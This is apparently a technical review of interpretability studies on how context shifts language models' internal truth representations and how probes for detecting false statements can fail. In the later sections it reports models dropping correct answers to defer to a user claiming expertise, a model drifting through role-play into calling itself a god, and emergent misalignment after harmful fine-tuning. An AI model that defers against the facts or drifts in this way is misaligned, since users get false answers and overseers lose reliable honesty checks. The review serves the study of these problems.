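Zhang and Lin propose that the wrong answer competes with the correct one. In their derivation, the shift Δ consists mainly of the wrong answer's vector, multiplied by some strength, plus a remainder. They extracted only the correct answer's vector, so they could not check whether Δ points towards the wrong answer, which would be the most direct test of their proposal. They also could not compute the product of Δ with the difference between the two answer vectors.

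Another problem is that Zhang and Lin do not specify whether their models answered MMLU questions with the letter of an option, as models usually do. If they did, the "truth direction" in the analysis is the output vector for a letter such as C, which is the same for a question about anatomy and one about contract law. A displacement away from C would then show that the model is less likely to write C, but not what has happened to its knowledge of anatomy. The output vectors for two letters may also be similar, which would violate the derivation's assumption that the right and wrong vectors are perpendicular.

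### Why rotation does not show that adoption is simulated

The inference from "the state rotated" to "the model only simulated adoption" has a more general flaw. The output step depends only on the final state's direction, so any context that changes the next-token probabilities must have rotated that state. Suppose a model was trained while the capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan. A user tells it that the city is called Astana again, and the model uses the new name in everything it writes afterwards, including a train timetable and a letter to the embassy. This is a clear case of integration, but the final state would still have to rotate for the model to write "Astana". Rotation at the output therefore can't show whether a change of answer is superficial.

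A study would need examples of both integration and resistance to tell them apart. Zhang and Lin have no group of trials in which the model integrated the claim, and none in which it resisted. They also did not test the fragility they predict, for instance by rewording the context or asking a follow-up question that depends on the false claim. The statement that parametric memory remains intact is true only in the sense that a prompt never changes a model's weights, so it would hold even if the model had thoroughly integrated the claim.

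The paper is also inconsistent on this point. When discussing the fall in the logits, Zhang and Lin write that the model "fundamentally reorganizes its internal representation" to prioritize the context, and does more than adopt it superficially at the output. A few paragraphs later, they describe the same change as a sideways shift that leaves the internal truth in place. The measurements are compatible with either description.

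The paper itself lists fewer limitations. It mentions that it tests only factual questions and three fairly small models, assumes that truth and context combine as linear vectors, and focuses on the final state before the output. That focus seems inconsistent with the layer-by-layer scan in the methods, and it leaves unclear which layers the average ratios and cosines describe.

### Appending the answer instead of arguing for it

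Marín wrote 300 questions, 100 each on financial compliance, medical protocols and transport. In 182 of them, a superficial cue favours the wrong answer, but background knowledge determines the right one. One question is whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Another 66 are controls in which the cue and the background knowledge agree, and in the remaining 52 the choice doesn't depend on specialist knowledge.

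Each model processed every question three times: alone, with the right answer appended, and with the wrong answer appended. Marín subtracted the state for the bare question from each of the other two states, which gave two displacements from the same starting point. This differs from putting a false sentence before the question, because the answer is already in the text and the model does not choose it. Marín also did not first check whether the model would have answered correctly by itself, so a preference for the wrong answer here does not count as compliance.

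Marín tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but excluded Qwen2 1.5B from the main results because its tokenizer split some answers into several pieces, so the measurement fell on a fragment of the answer. Its results were flat at every layer. Very small models can still show the effect, since Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller, did. Marín leaves open whether there is a minimum size.

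In the other six models, the two displacements had almost the same average length. Marín divided the length of the right-answer displacement by that of the wrong-answer displacement, and the mean ratio was within 1.2 per cent of 1 in every model at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The largest deviation was 5.5 per cent, at the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. The directions differed much more. The cosine between the displacements started at 1.00 and fell to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers, an angle of about 37 to 49 degrees.

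A mean ratio near 1 could hide large differences that cancel out, with the wrong answer producing the longer displacement for some questions and the shorter one for others. Individual ratios did vary, with standard deviations up to 0.22, as Marín acknowledges. The conclusion survives this objection. If r and s are the two lengths and θ is the angle between the displacements, the squared distance between the end states is

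(r − s)² + 2rs(1 − cos θ)

If one displacement for a question is 20 per cent longer than the other and the cosine between them is 0.80, the difference in length contributes only about 8 per cent of the squared distance, and the angle contributes the rest. For typical questions, length contributes even less.

The pattern's relation to truth is less clear. Two answers of the same kind, such as "drive" and "walk", might move the state by similar amounts whichever is right. The displacements also resemble each other because they start from the same state. If the three states were unrelated, with equal lengths and at right angles to one another, the two displacements would have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.5. Equal lengths and a moderately positive cosine can therefore arise without any factual processing. The 52 neutral questions could have tested this, but Marín reports the displacement ratios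 only for all 300 questions together.

### Where the measurement was taken

The starting cosine of 1.00 is puzzling. At the embedding layer, before any processing, the state at a position is the embedding of the token there. If one run ends in "drive" and the other in "walk", the embeddings differ, so the displacements should too. A cosine of 1.00 suggests that both runs had the same token at the measured position.

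The sample answers in the paper's appendix may explain the reported starting cosine of 1.00. Marín describes every answer as a single token, but the samples are one or two full sentences. For example, the right answer to a question about a retired investor starts with "Treasury bonds" and then explains the default risk of the alternative. If the models processed these sentences and the code read the state at the final full stop, the starting cosine would be 1.00. The displacements would then reflect two explanations that differ in content and length, and the design would no longer isolate the correctness of one word.

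The same samples cast doubt on an apparent finding that models attend more to the relevant facts when they answer correctly. Marín marked the words that carry the decisive background knowledge and measured their share of the attention from the answer position, which was 60 to 65 per cent after right answers and 42 to 47 per cent after wrong ones. For the investor question, however, only one of the five marked words, "retired", occurs in the question. The other four, "default", "risk", "inappropriate" and "retiree", occur in the explanation that belongs to the right answer. If the models saw the explanations, the right-answer runs contained more of the marked words, which could account for the higher share.

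Probes trained to distinguish right-answer runs from wrong-answer runs were most accurate between about a fifth and a half of the way through the network, at 74 to 85 per cent depending on the model, then lost 7 to 12 points by the end. Transfer between finance and medicine scored 0.80 to 0.96 at the final layer, but transfer to or from transport scored only 0.52 to 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The probes therefore detected something partly specific to the subject, which may have included the wording of the answers as well as their truth.

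### Rejection or conformity

The word "reject" in the title refers to a second measurement, the commitment ratio. To compute it, Marín applied the logit lens at every layer and divided the probability of the right token by the combined probability of the right and wrong tokens. A ratio of 0.5 means the two tokens are equally probable. A ratio of 0.08 means the wrong token is 11.5 times as probable as the right one.

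| Model | Ratio at the final layer, right answer appended | Lowest ratio at any layer, wrong answer appended | Depth of the lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.93 | 0.08 | 100% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 87% |

After a wrong answer, every model favoured the wrong token. "Rejection" is an odd word for this, because a model that rejected the wrong answer might be expected to favour the right token next, as if to correct the text, which would put its ratio above 0.5. Marín uses the word only to describe how the pattern looks from outside and makes no causal claim. He argues that simple context-following can hardly explain the asymmetry, because a model that treated both answers as equally valid would stay near 0.5 in both runs.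 But a model that follows its context would favour the right token after the right answer and the wrong token after the wrong one, as all six did.

The two columns of ratios also aren't directly comparable, since one comes from the final layer and the other from whichever layer had the lowest value. Only in Gemma are these the same layer. There, Gemma favoured the right token by about 13 to 1 after a right answer and the wrong token by 11.5 to 1 after a wrong one, so the asymmetry nearly vanishes. In the other five models the lowest ratio comes at an earlier layer, and a preference there may not survive to the output. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes a "wrong-dip" in the internal preferences of aligned models at 25 to 90 per cent of depth, followed by a late recovery of the right answer.

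It is also unclear what the ratio measures. The model uses the last state to predict the next token, so after "Should I drive or walk? Walk" the ratio compares the probabilities that the next word is "drive" or "walk". Both may be very small, and the ratio can then be far from 1 even though the model is unlikely to write either word. Language models also tend to repeat recent words, which alone would push the ratio towards the appended answer.

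Marín says the most helpful missing control would be another run with an unrelated token of similar frequency, such as "Tuesday" instead of "walk". If the model preferred "Tuesday" to "drive" by a similar margin, the low ratios would reflect a general tendency to accommodate whatever the text contains. A much weaker preference for "Tuesday" would suggest that the plausible wrong answer has an effect of its own. The study also lacks the ratio for the bare question, which would show whether the model preferred the right answer before any token was appended. Without these controls, the study can't distinguish rejection of a wrong answer from conformity to it.

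### The patching result and its revision

Marín also tested whether a single layer produces the preference for the wrong token. He replaced the state entering one layer of the wrong-answer run with the corresponding state from the right-answer run and measured how far the right token's logit recovered. As in the patching experiment of Naranjo Coronel and colleagues, 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. In LLaMA-2 13B the average recovery was between −0.05 and 0.01 in the early, middle and late layers. In Mistral 7B it was between 0.16 and 0.23, and it reached 0.32 on the questions with a misleading cue. The standard deviations were close to 1 throughout. Marín reports this as a null result, which he considers compatible with processing spread over many layers or with a local mechanism that the method missed.

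The July 2026 revision excludes StableLM-2 1.6B from the null result and limits the causal conclusion to the other two models. An earlier version had included StableLM-2 because its recovery was about 1 at every layer, so no layer stood out. The revision attributes that figure to an indexing error that made the patch insert states from near the end of the network at every layer.

The remaining null result also has a problem. If the answers are single tokens, the two runs are identical up to the last position, because a later token can't affect the states at earlier positions. Once the patch replaces the state at the last position, the rest of the network receives the same inputs as in the right-answer run and has to produce the same logits. Recovery should therefore be 1 at every layer, whether the computation happens in one layer or is spread across all of them. The later layers still run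 on the patched state, so it doesn't matter that, as Marín argues, a patch at the first layer cannot supply their computation.

An average near 0 therefore suggests a fault in the procedure, or answers longer than one token. With longer answers, the rest of the wrong answer would remain in the text, where attention could still read it. Even then, recovery should approach 1 in the last layers, because few layers remain to read it, but the late-layer average in LLaMA-2 was −0.05. The result is therefore not evidence of where or how widely the network processes the conflict. Marín has released a corrected implementation that records and inserts states through the same mechanism, but leaves new runs on StableLM-2, Gemma 2 and the smaller models to later work.

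## How context changes the direction that separates true from false

Context can also change the truth vector, the difference between a model's hidden states for the true and the false completion of a statement. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured this change in four models and found that contradicting context turned the vector more than agreeing context did. Differences in passage length don't seem to explain the result. However, the angle by which the vector turned would be the same whichever completion was true, so it is limited evidence about how the models represent truth.

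### Four prompts for each statement

Adarsh and colleagues put each statement into four prompts. Two prompts told the model to support the statement and two told it to refute it, and one prompt in each pair included a context passage. The first token of the output was always a closing bracket, which made the runs easier to compare. They recorded the hidden state at the last position of each prompt, in every layer, and used the data set's labels to decide which completion was true. This gives two truth vectors per statement and layer:

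v(without) = h(true, without context) − h(false, without context)

v(with) = h(true, with context) − h(false, with context)

The directional change is the angle between them:

θ = arccos( v(with) · v(without) / (‖v(with)‖ ‖v(without)‖) )

They calculated θ for each statement separately and then averaged the angles.

The second measure, relative magnitude, compares the lengths of the two vectors. The printed formula divides the squared lengths, but the text and a diagram describe a ratio of unsquared lengths, ‖v(with)‖ / ‖v(without)‖. The unsquared ratio is probably the intended one, although the paper does not state which version produced the numbers. A value of 1.34 means that context moved the true and false states 34 per cent further apart if the lengths are unsquared, and about 16 per cent if they are squared.

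The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, all trained to follow instructions. The eight data subsets cover fact-checks, film synopses, a legal task of judging whether a bill is relevant to a company, and the contradicting and agreeing passages from ConflictQA.

### Three phases across the layers

In all four models, θ started near 90 degrees, fell sharply in the middle layers without reaching zero, and then either levelled off or rose again. In Llama and Mistral, θ began to fall around layer 9 and was lowest near layer 15. In Qwen and SmolLM, it began to fall around layers 14 to 16 and was lowest between layers 20 and 25.

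The fact that the directions are nearly orthogonal in the early layers probably means little. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that these layers mostly process syntax, so a "truth" direction there may not be very meaningful, and their probes were usually less accurate there. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

In the late layers, θ stayed flat for most subsets, but it rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen for the contradicting ConflictQA passages and the political fact-checks. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that signals from the context and from stored knowledge continue to compete in these layers, but they did not test this explanation.

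### Changes in length

The distance between true and false states usually peaked in the middle layers. The table gives the average relative magnitude in the final layer.

| Data subset | Statements | Average context, words | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography fact-checks | 982 | 154 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Political fact-checks | 907 | 115 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
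| Science fact-checks | 618 | 129 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Film synopses | 1,736 | 458 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Legal, bill as context | 500 | 185 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Legal, company as context | 500 | 658 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| ConflictQA, contradicting | 1,244 | 82 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| ConflictQA, agreeing | 1,244 | 51 | 1.34 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

Context lengthened the vector significantly in 20 of the 32 combinations, including seven in Llama. The averages may exaggerate the increase, because averaging ratios gives increases more weight than equivalent decreases. If context doubled the length for one statement and halved it for another, the average ratio would be 1.25.

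Adarsh and colleagues state in their abstract that conflicting context produces larger geometric changes than agreeing context. In the final layer, this is true for the angle, but for length it is true only in SmolLM. In the other three models, agreeing passages gave the higher length ratio.

### Random text as a control

Any added text might turn the truth vector, so Adarsh and colleagues repeated the measurement with five kinds of irrelevant context: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other statements in the same data set. The first four had the same number of words as the passage they replaced.

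This control helps address the objection to the ConflictQA result that the contradicting passages were longer, averaging 82 words against 51. The next table shows how much more each type of passage turned the final-layer vector than Wikipedia text of the same length. The last column subtracts the second figure from the first.

| Model | Contradicting passage minus Wikipedia text | Agreeing passage minus Wikipedia text | Difference |
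|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.10° | −7.00° | 25.10° |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16.18° | 4.89° | 11.29° |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.49° | −7.94° | 7.45° |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.94° | 1.73° | 3.21° |

The contradicting passages still turned the vector more in every model, so length is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The difference is modest in the two smaller models.

The two averages may also cover different statements, because Adarsh and colleagues kept only those for which a model followed the instruction in all four prompts. Llama did so in 51 per cent of cases with the contradicting passages and 41 per cent with the agreeing ones. This part of ConflictQA also uses answers and passages generated with GPT-4. Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their much smaller models may lack that knowledge, in which case a "contradicting" passage may not contradict anything the model learned.

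They also conclude that larger models distinguish relevant from random context mainly by angle, and smaller models mainly by length. In Llama and Mistral, relevant context turned the vector more than random text did in most subsets, with the legal task as the main exception. In Qwen and SmolLM, relevant context usually turned the vector no more than random text did, but it lengthened the vector more. They attribute this to smaller models having fewer dimensions (2,048 in SmolLM against 5,120 in Mistral), which leaves less room for each context to have its own direction.

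The evidence for a size effect is thin. Each group has only two models, and all four models come from different families. The tests also count only cases in which relevant context turned the vector more than random text did. On the film statements, the right synopsis turned Qwen's vector 12 degrees less than random Wikipedia text did. The analysis treats this as no directional sensitivity, even though the angles for relevant and irrelevant context clearly differ.

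### Whether the angle measures truth

Neither θ nor the relative magnitude depends on which completion is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its truth vectors but leave the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. The two measures compare the state after an instruction to support a statement with the state after an instruction to refute it. The difference between these states includes any information about truth, but it also reflects the fact that one run is about to produce "Yes" and the other "No".

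The contradicting passages could still have turned the vector for a reason related to truth. For example, a truth vector might have a component of 3 for the instructed word and 1 for how well the completion fits the available evidence. If an agreeing passage raises the second component to 2 and a contradicting passage lowers it to −2, the vector has the same length in both cases but turns by 15 degrees in the first and 52 in the second. This would fit the ConflictQA angles, although the study can't separate the two components.

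Adarsh and colleagues found that θ correlated only weakly with the change in the model's output, measured as the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False", in all four models. Relative magnitude correlated more strongly in the middle layers for some subsets, at 0.6 to 0.8, but not consistently. The measuring position may partly explain the weak correlations, since the model's next token there is a closing bracket whichever answer follows.

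A larger θ is not evidence that the model used context better, either. The contradicting passages gave the largest angles, and because the prompts fixed every answer in advance, the experiment couldn't measure whether a passage helped or misled the model.

### Steering along the averaged vector

In an appendix, Adarsh and colleagues tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They built a steering vector of length 1 from the average true and false states in 80 per cent of the data, then added multiples of it to the states for the remaining 20 per cent. At the layer and strength that worked best, 98 to 100 per cent of outputs changed label in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, except for Llama on political claims without context, where 71 per cent did. Qwen was much less consistent, with a low of 11 per cent on statements with contradicting ConflictQA passages.

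The averaged direction can therefore control the answer in three of the models, but only at high strengths. In Llama the best strengths were 10 to 15, about the length of the average hidden state that Gupta and colleagues measured in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Adarsh and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. The averaged direction is also a better candidate for a truth direction than the single-statement vectors used to compute θ, because averaging cancels the difference between "Yes" and "No" when true and false statements are equally common. The single-statement vectors still contain that difference.

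### What a turned vector does to a fixed probe

Many proposals for detecting false statements train a probe once, on short statements without context, and then apply it everywhere. Let w be the probe's weights. The gap between its scores for the true and the false completion is w · v, where v is the truth vector. If w points along the truth vector without context, then

gap with context / gap without context = (‖v(with)‖ / ‖v(without)‖) × cos θ

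With a length ratio of 1.34, the vector can turn by 42 degrees before the gap falls below its original size. At 60 degrees, two thirds of the original gap remains. At 90 degrees the probe can't separate the two completions, and beyond that it scores the false one higher.

A large angle doesn't always harm a probe. In the earlier example, context changed the truth vector from (3, 0, 0) to (3, −6, 0), a turn of 63 degrees. A probe that uses only the first number measures a gap of 3 both times, because the vector grew enough to offset the turn.

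A probe can also fail when θ is zero. If context adds the same vector to the true and the false state, the truth vector does not change, but both scores may rise above the probe's threshold for calling a statement true.

### Truth directions differ between tasks and instructions

Truth directions also differ between tasks, even without conflicting context. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct on seven data sets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and only similar tasks, such as two sets of trivia questions, had higher cosines. The word "orthogonal" overstates this result, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. A probe trained on six tasks also did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh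 itself. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) similarly reports no cosine above 0.31 between the directions for three tasks in five models.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that low cosines do not rule out a shared direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth, such as definitions or events in fiction, worked well on the other four. A probe trained on all the study's data sets together worked well on each of them. The researchers propose that a model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of the two.

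They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's task. It accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in transfer. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot accounted for 98 per cent:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Each state had 8,192 numbers, but the states varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights in the remaining directions are largely noise, which lowers the ordinary cosine without affecting the predictions. This is probably less of a problem for θ, because Adarsh and colleagues compared differences between actual states, which can only have small components in directions where the states barely vary.

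The results contradict each other less than the titles suggest. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on the kinds of data they had trained it on, while Azizian and colleagues tested theirs on a task absent from its training data. A shared direction can exist but be hard to find without examples from the task being tested.

Ying and colleagues report a probe failure that is especially relevant to knowledge conflicts. They collected cases in which a model answered a science question, then switched to a different answer because a user who claimed expertise preferred it. Probes trained on ordinary facts hardly detected these switches, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The joint probe could detect them, so the information was present in the hidden states. Further training for chat seems to have made the problem worse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained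 on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on these cases before that training and 0.62 after it.

Even an instruction that adds no information about the subject can rotate a truth direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", first alone and then after the question "Is the following correct?". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes for simple factual statements were almost orthogonal. In some layers, a probe trained without the question did much worse when the question was present. How well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on positive statements classified negated ones almost perfectly backwards, apparently because it had learned something about the presence of "not".

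By itself, a turned truth direction is weak evidence of conflict, because asking a model to check a sentence can be enough to turn it.

### Premises and conversations

The experiments so far compare directions obtained in different settings. Another approach is to keep one direction fixed and measure how context moves statements along it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes on hypotheses without premises, then tested them with premises added. For one probe on Llama-2-7B, the average probability that a hypothesis was true rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when a premise supported it and fell to 0.24 when a premise contradicted it. A statement's position along the fixed direction therefore depends at least partly on context, even though the probe was trained without context.

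Irrelevant text also affects the probes' scores. Replacing the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence changed the scores by about as much as the real premise did. These errors were smaller for probes trained with premises present. In a separate test on Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states of the premises along the direction, towards "false". The scores of the hypotheses those premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws the inference, though perhaps a small one.

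Over a longer conversation, the scores can reverse. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions about basic facts, and recorded its score for each possible answer. For each question, they subtracted the score of the non-factual answer from the score of the factual one, then added up these differences over all questions. Each difference is the product w · v from the formula above, so a negative total means that the truth vectors now point, on balance, against the probe's direction.

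In their first test, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The total became negative. They trained later probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts so that the probes would not merely track which answer was expected.

Even the better probes reversed when Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations, one in which a model comes to claim consciousness and another in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the probes scored non-factual answers about its topic higher than factual ones. Scores for unrelated science questions stayed roughly the same, so checking the probes on ordinary facts during the conversation would not reveal that they had failed on the topic under discussion.

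The model's answers also changed after the conversation. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. The probe's readings broadly agreed with the model's new answers, so they couldn't reveal a stored answer that differed from what it said.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at a user's request, had very little effect on the scores. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid much of the change. Such quick changes would be surprising if the conversation had permanently replaced what the model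 knew. They are weaker evidence about whether the model used the new claims in its reasoning while it played the part.

A fixed direction can also fail to control the model as intended. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction that pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty context pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the direction worked roughly as intended. They tested only a few conversations, and the effect was weak or absent in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

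Role-play doesn't always change probe scores this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. When a system prompt assigned the role, the model took on the identity in every test, but its probe scores for these claims changed little. Scores fell less for false claims the figure would have accepted than for false claims he would have rejected on the same topics.

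Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. This training did turn the truth direction. In the Llama version, the cosine between the truth probes for the original and retrained models was about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. This effect isn't directly comparable with that of a prompt, because training changes the model's weights.

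The two groups may disagree about role-play because they measured different things at different points in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues read the hidden state at the word "yes" or "no" in the model's own reply, after several turns in which it had defended related claims. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a statement in the user's message, although they got similar results with the statement in the model's turn. The models and topics also differed. Nobody has yet run both measurements on the same conversation. Doing so would show whether the scores for a model's own answers can reverse while the scores for the same claims as plain statements stay the same.

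## Which components produce the shift, and how conflicts are detected from activations

When a false sentence shifts a model's hidden representations, attention heads and feed-forward layers produce the shift together. Their roles aren't fixed, because the same head can favour the stored answer in one prompt and the context's answer in another. From the middle layers onwards, probes can often detect that a passage contradicts stored knowledge and, a few layers later, predict which answer the model will give. None of the detection studies described below tests whether the model has integrated the new claim.

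### How the two answers reach the last position

Because a hidden state is a running sum, the displacement is a sum too. When both prompts end in the same token, models such as Llama and Qwen give the last position the same starting vector, which cancels in the subtraction:

Δ = Σ [a(l, with) − a(l, without)] + Σ [m(l, with) − m(l, without)]

Each bracket is the direct contribution of one attention part or one MLP. That component's total effect may be larger or smaller, because later layers take the changed state as input and compute different updates.

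The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes the dot product of a query vector from the last position with a key vector from every position and turns the products into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the positions' value vectors, and an output matrix converts the average into an update. In the prompt "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", a head in an early layer adds information about the preceding word, "of", to the state at "Italy". At the final "of", a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to the position with that information and adds a vector that raises the logit of "Italy". Olsson and colleagues described this copying mechanism, called induction, in 2022.

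The stored answer depends more on the feed-forward layers. Leaving out a constant, an MLP computes

m(x) = Σ σ(k_i · x + b_i) v_i

where k_i holds the input weights of neuron i, v_i is its output vector, b_i is a learned number, and σ keeps the neuron's activation low when the state x matches k_i poorly. A neuron that responds to states about Poland could, for example, add a vector that raises the logit of "Warsaw". Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, summarise earlier work in which researchers proposed that feed-forward layers store facts in this way and attention heads then retrieve them. If so, attention delivers both answers to the last position.

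In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) tested the roles of different components by training different parts of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They invented 1,600 entities, gave each a five-digit code, and trained adapters (small additions to the weights) to recall the codes in 53 wordings, while keeping the original weights fixed. The table shows how well each version recalled the memorised codes and how well it could still read a code from the prompt.

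| Weights with an adapter | Recalled memorised codes | Read codes from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, queries and keys | 12% | 95% |
| Attention, values | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 0% |

The feed-forward adapter stored the codes best, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because feed-forward matrices are larger, so their adapters have more trainable parameters. The original model could read the codes from context more than 99 per cent of the time. The training rewarded recall and included no examples of reading a code from context, so the zeros in the last column don't show that strong memories normally prevent a model from reading its prompt.

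### Memory heads and context heads

In 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed that some attention heads promote only stored knowledge and others only the context. They located these "memory heads" and "context heads" by patching, then removed one kind to favour the other. The method worked well when the conflict was a single false sentence.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) repeated this kind of test with more than one type of conflict. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for capital cities in three settings: with no context, after one false sentence, and after a paragraph of persuasive false evidence. They then set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability of each answer.

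Removing the attention part or MLP of almost any layer made the stored answer less likely when there was no context, but more likely after a persuasive paragraph. Part of this reversal may only reflect how much room the probability had to move. In another experiment with persuasive paragraphs, the stored answer started at 3 per cent, so it could rise much further than it could fall.

Results for individual heads are better evidence that roles change. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by how much removing each one raised the context's answer after one false sentence. They then removed the top four in the persuasive-paragraph setting. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

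| Head removed (layer, head) | One sentence: context's answer | One sentence: stored answer | Paragraph: context's answer | Paragraph: stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

After one false sentence, all four heads supported the stored answer, since removing them made it less likely. The paper calls them context heads, though the usual definition implies the opposite. After a persuasive paragraph, heads (9, 3) and (13, 5) supported the context's answer instead. Choosing the four heads with the largest effects in one setting would tend to make their effects smaller in another, but it wouldn't by itself produce reversals this large. These are only four heads in one small model, and the table gives no measure of uncertainty.

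The benefits of removing individual heads did not add up when several were removed together. In the persuasive-paragraph setting, removing the top-ranked head raised the probability of the stored answer from 3 to 12 per cent. Removing the top three raised it to 24 per cent, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that removing an early head changes the inputs to later heads, and so changes what those heads do. Their method for controlling the answer avoids this by recording the outputs of selected heads in an undisturbed first run of the model, then adding scaled copies of them in a second run.

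These results weaken the view that the displacement is a context signal added to an otherwise unchanged memory computation. Zhang and Lin's claim that a compliant model bypasses its stored answer seems to require something like this view. One could test it using the sum of contributions. If the stored answer is intact and only outweighed, the components that supply "Warsaw" should add about as much along its answer vector with the false sentence as without it. Marín's patching experiment can't show where the computation happens, because its null result probably comes from a fault in the procedure.

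### Entropy neurons

Tighidet and colleagues studied a small set of neurons in the last feed-forward layer that appear to restrain copying. These entropy neurons write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, so they have little direct effect on the ranking of tokens. They mainly change the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens.

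A vector in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero can still lengthen the hidden state and so make the probabilities more even. Zhang and Lin looked for this dilution in their three models, and here identifiable neurons produce it.

Tighidet and colleagues used prompts like the one about Paris and Italy, choosing false answers to which the model assigned very low probability. They replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average over the data set, and did the same to 100 randomly chosen sets of other neurons for comparison. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, this involved 12 entropy neurons, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the layer.

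| Original answer in Phi-1.5 | New answer | Entropy neurons averaged | Random neurons averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the stored nor the context's | Context's | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Stored | Context's | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Context's | Stored | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The neurons clearly have more effect than random ones, but they rarely switch the model between the stored answer and the context's. The main change is from some other answer to the context's. Phi-1.5 kept the stored answer in 99.5 per cent of the cases where it originally gave it, and changes between the stored answer and the context's went both ways at similar rates. In Llama-3-8B, the highest reported rate of switching to the context's answer was 6.2 per cent.

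Dilution alone can't explain even these changes in a model such as Llama, which uses RMSNorm. The researchers always took the token with the highest score, and dilution doesn't change which token that is. The last feed-forward layer also can't act indirectly, because no layer follows it. The changes must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on the scores, which matter when two tokens are almost tied.

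### What a detector can find

A probe can only learn the distinction that its training labels make. If the labels separate passages that agree with stored knowledge from passages that contradict it, the probe may learn to detect conflict. To predict whether the model will answer from the passage or from stored knowledge, researchers need to train the probe only on contradicting passages, labelled by the answer the model gave. To detect whether the model has integrated a claim, they would need to label cases by how the model uses the claim afterwards. For example, if a passage says that London is the capital of Poland, the label could record whether the model then places the Polish capital on the Thames or the Vistula.

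A model could represent a conflict and still give either answer, and it could give the context's answer with or without integrating the context. A method that detects one of these from activations therefore may not detect the others.

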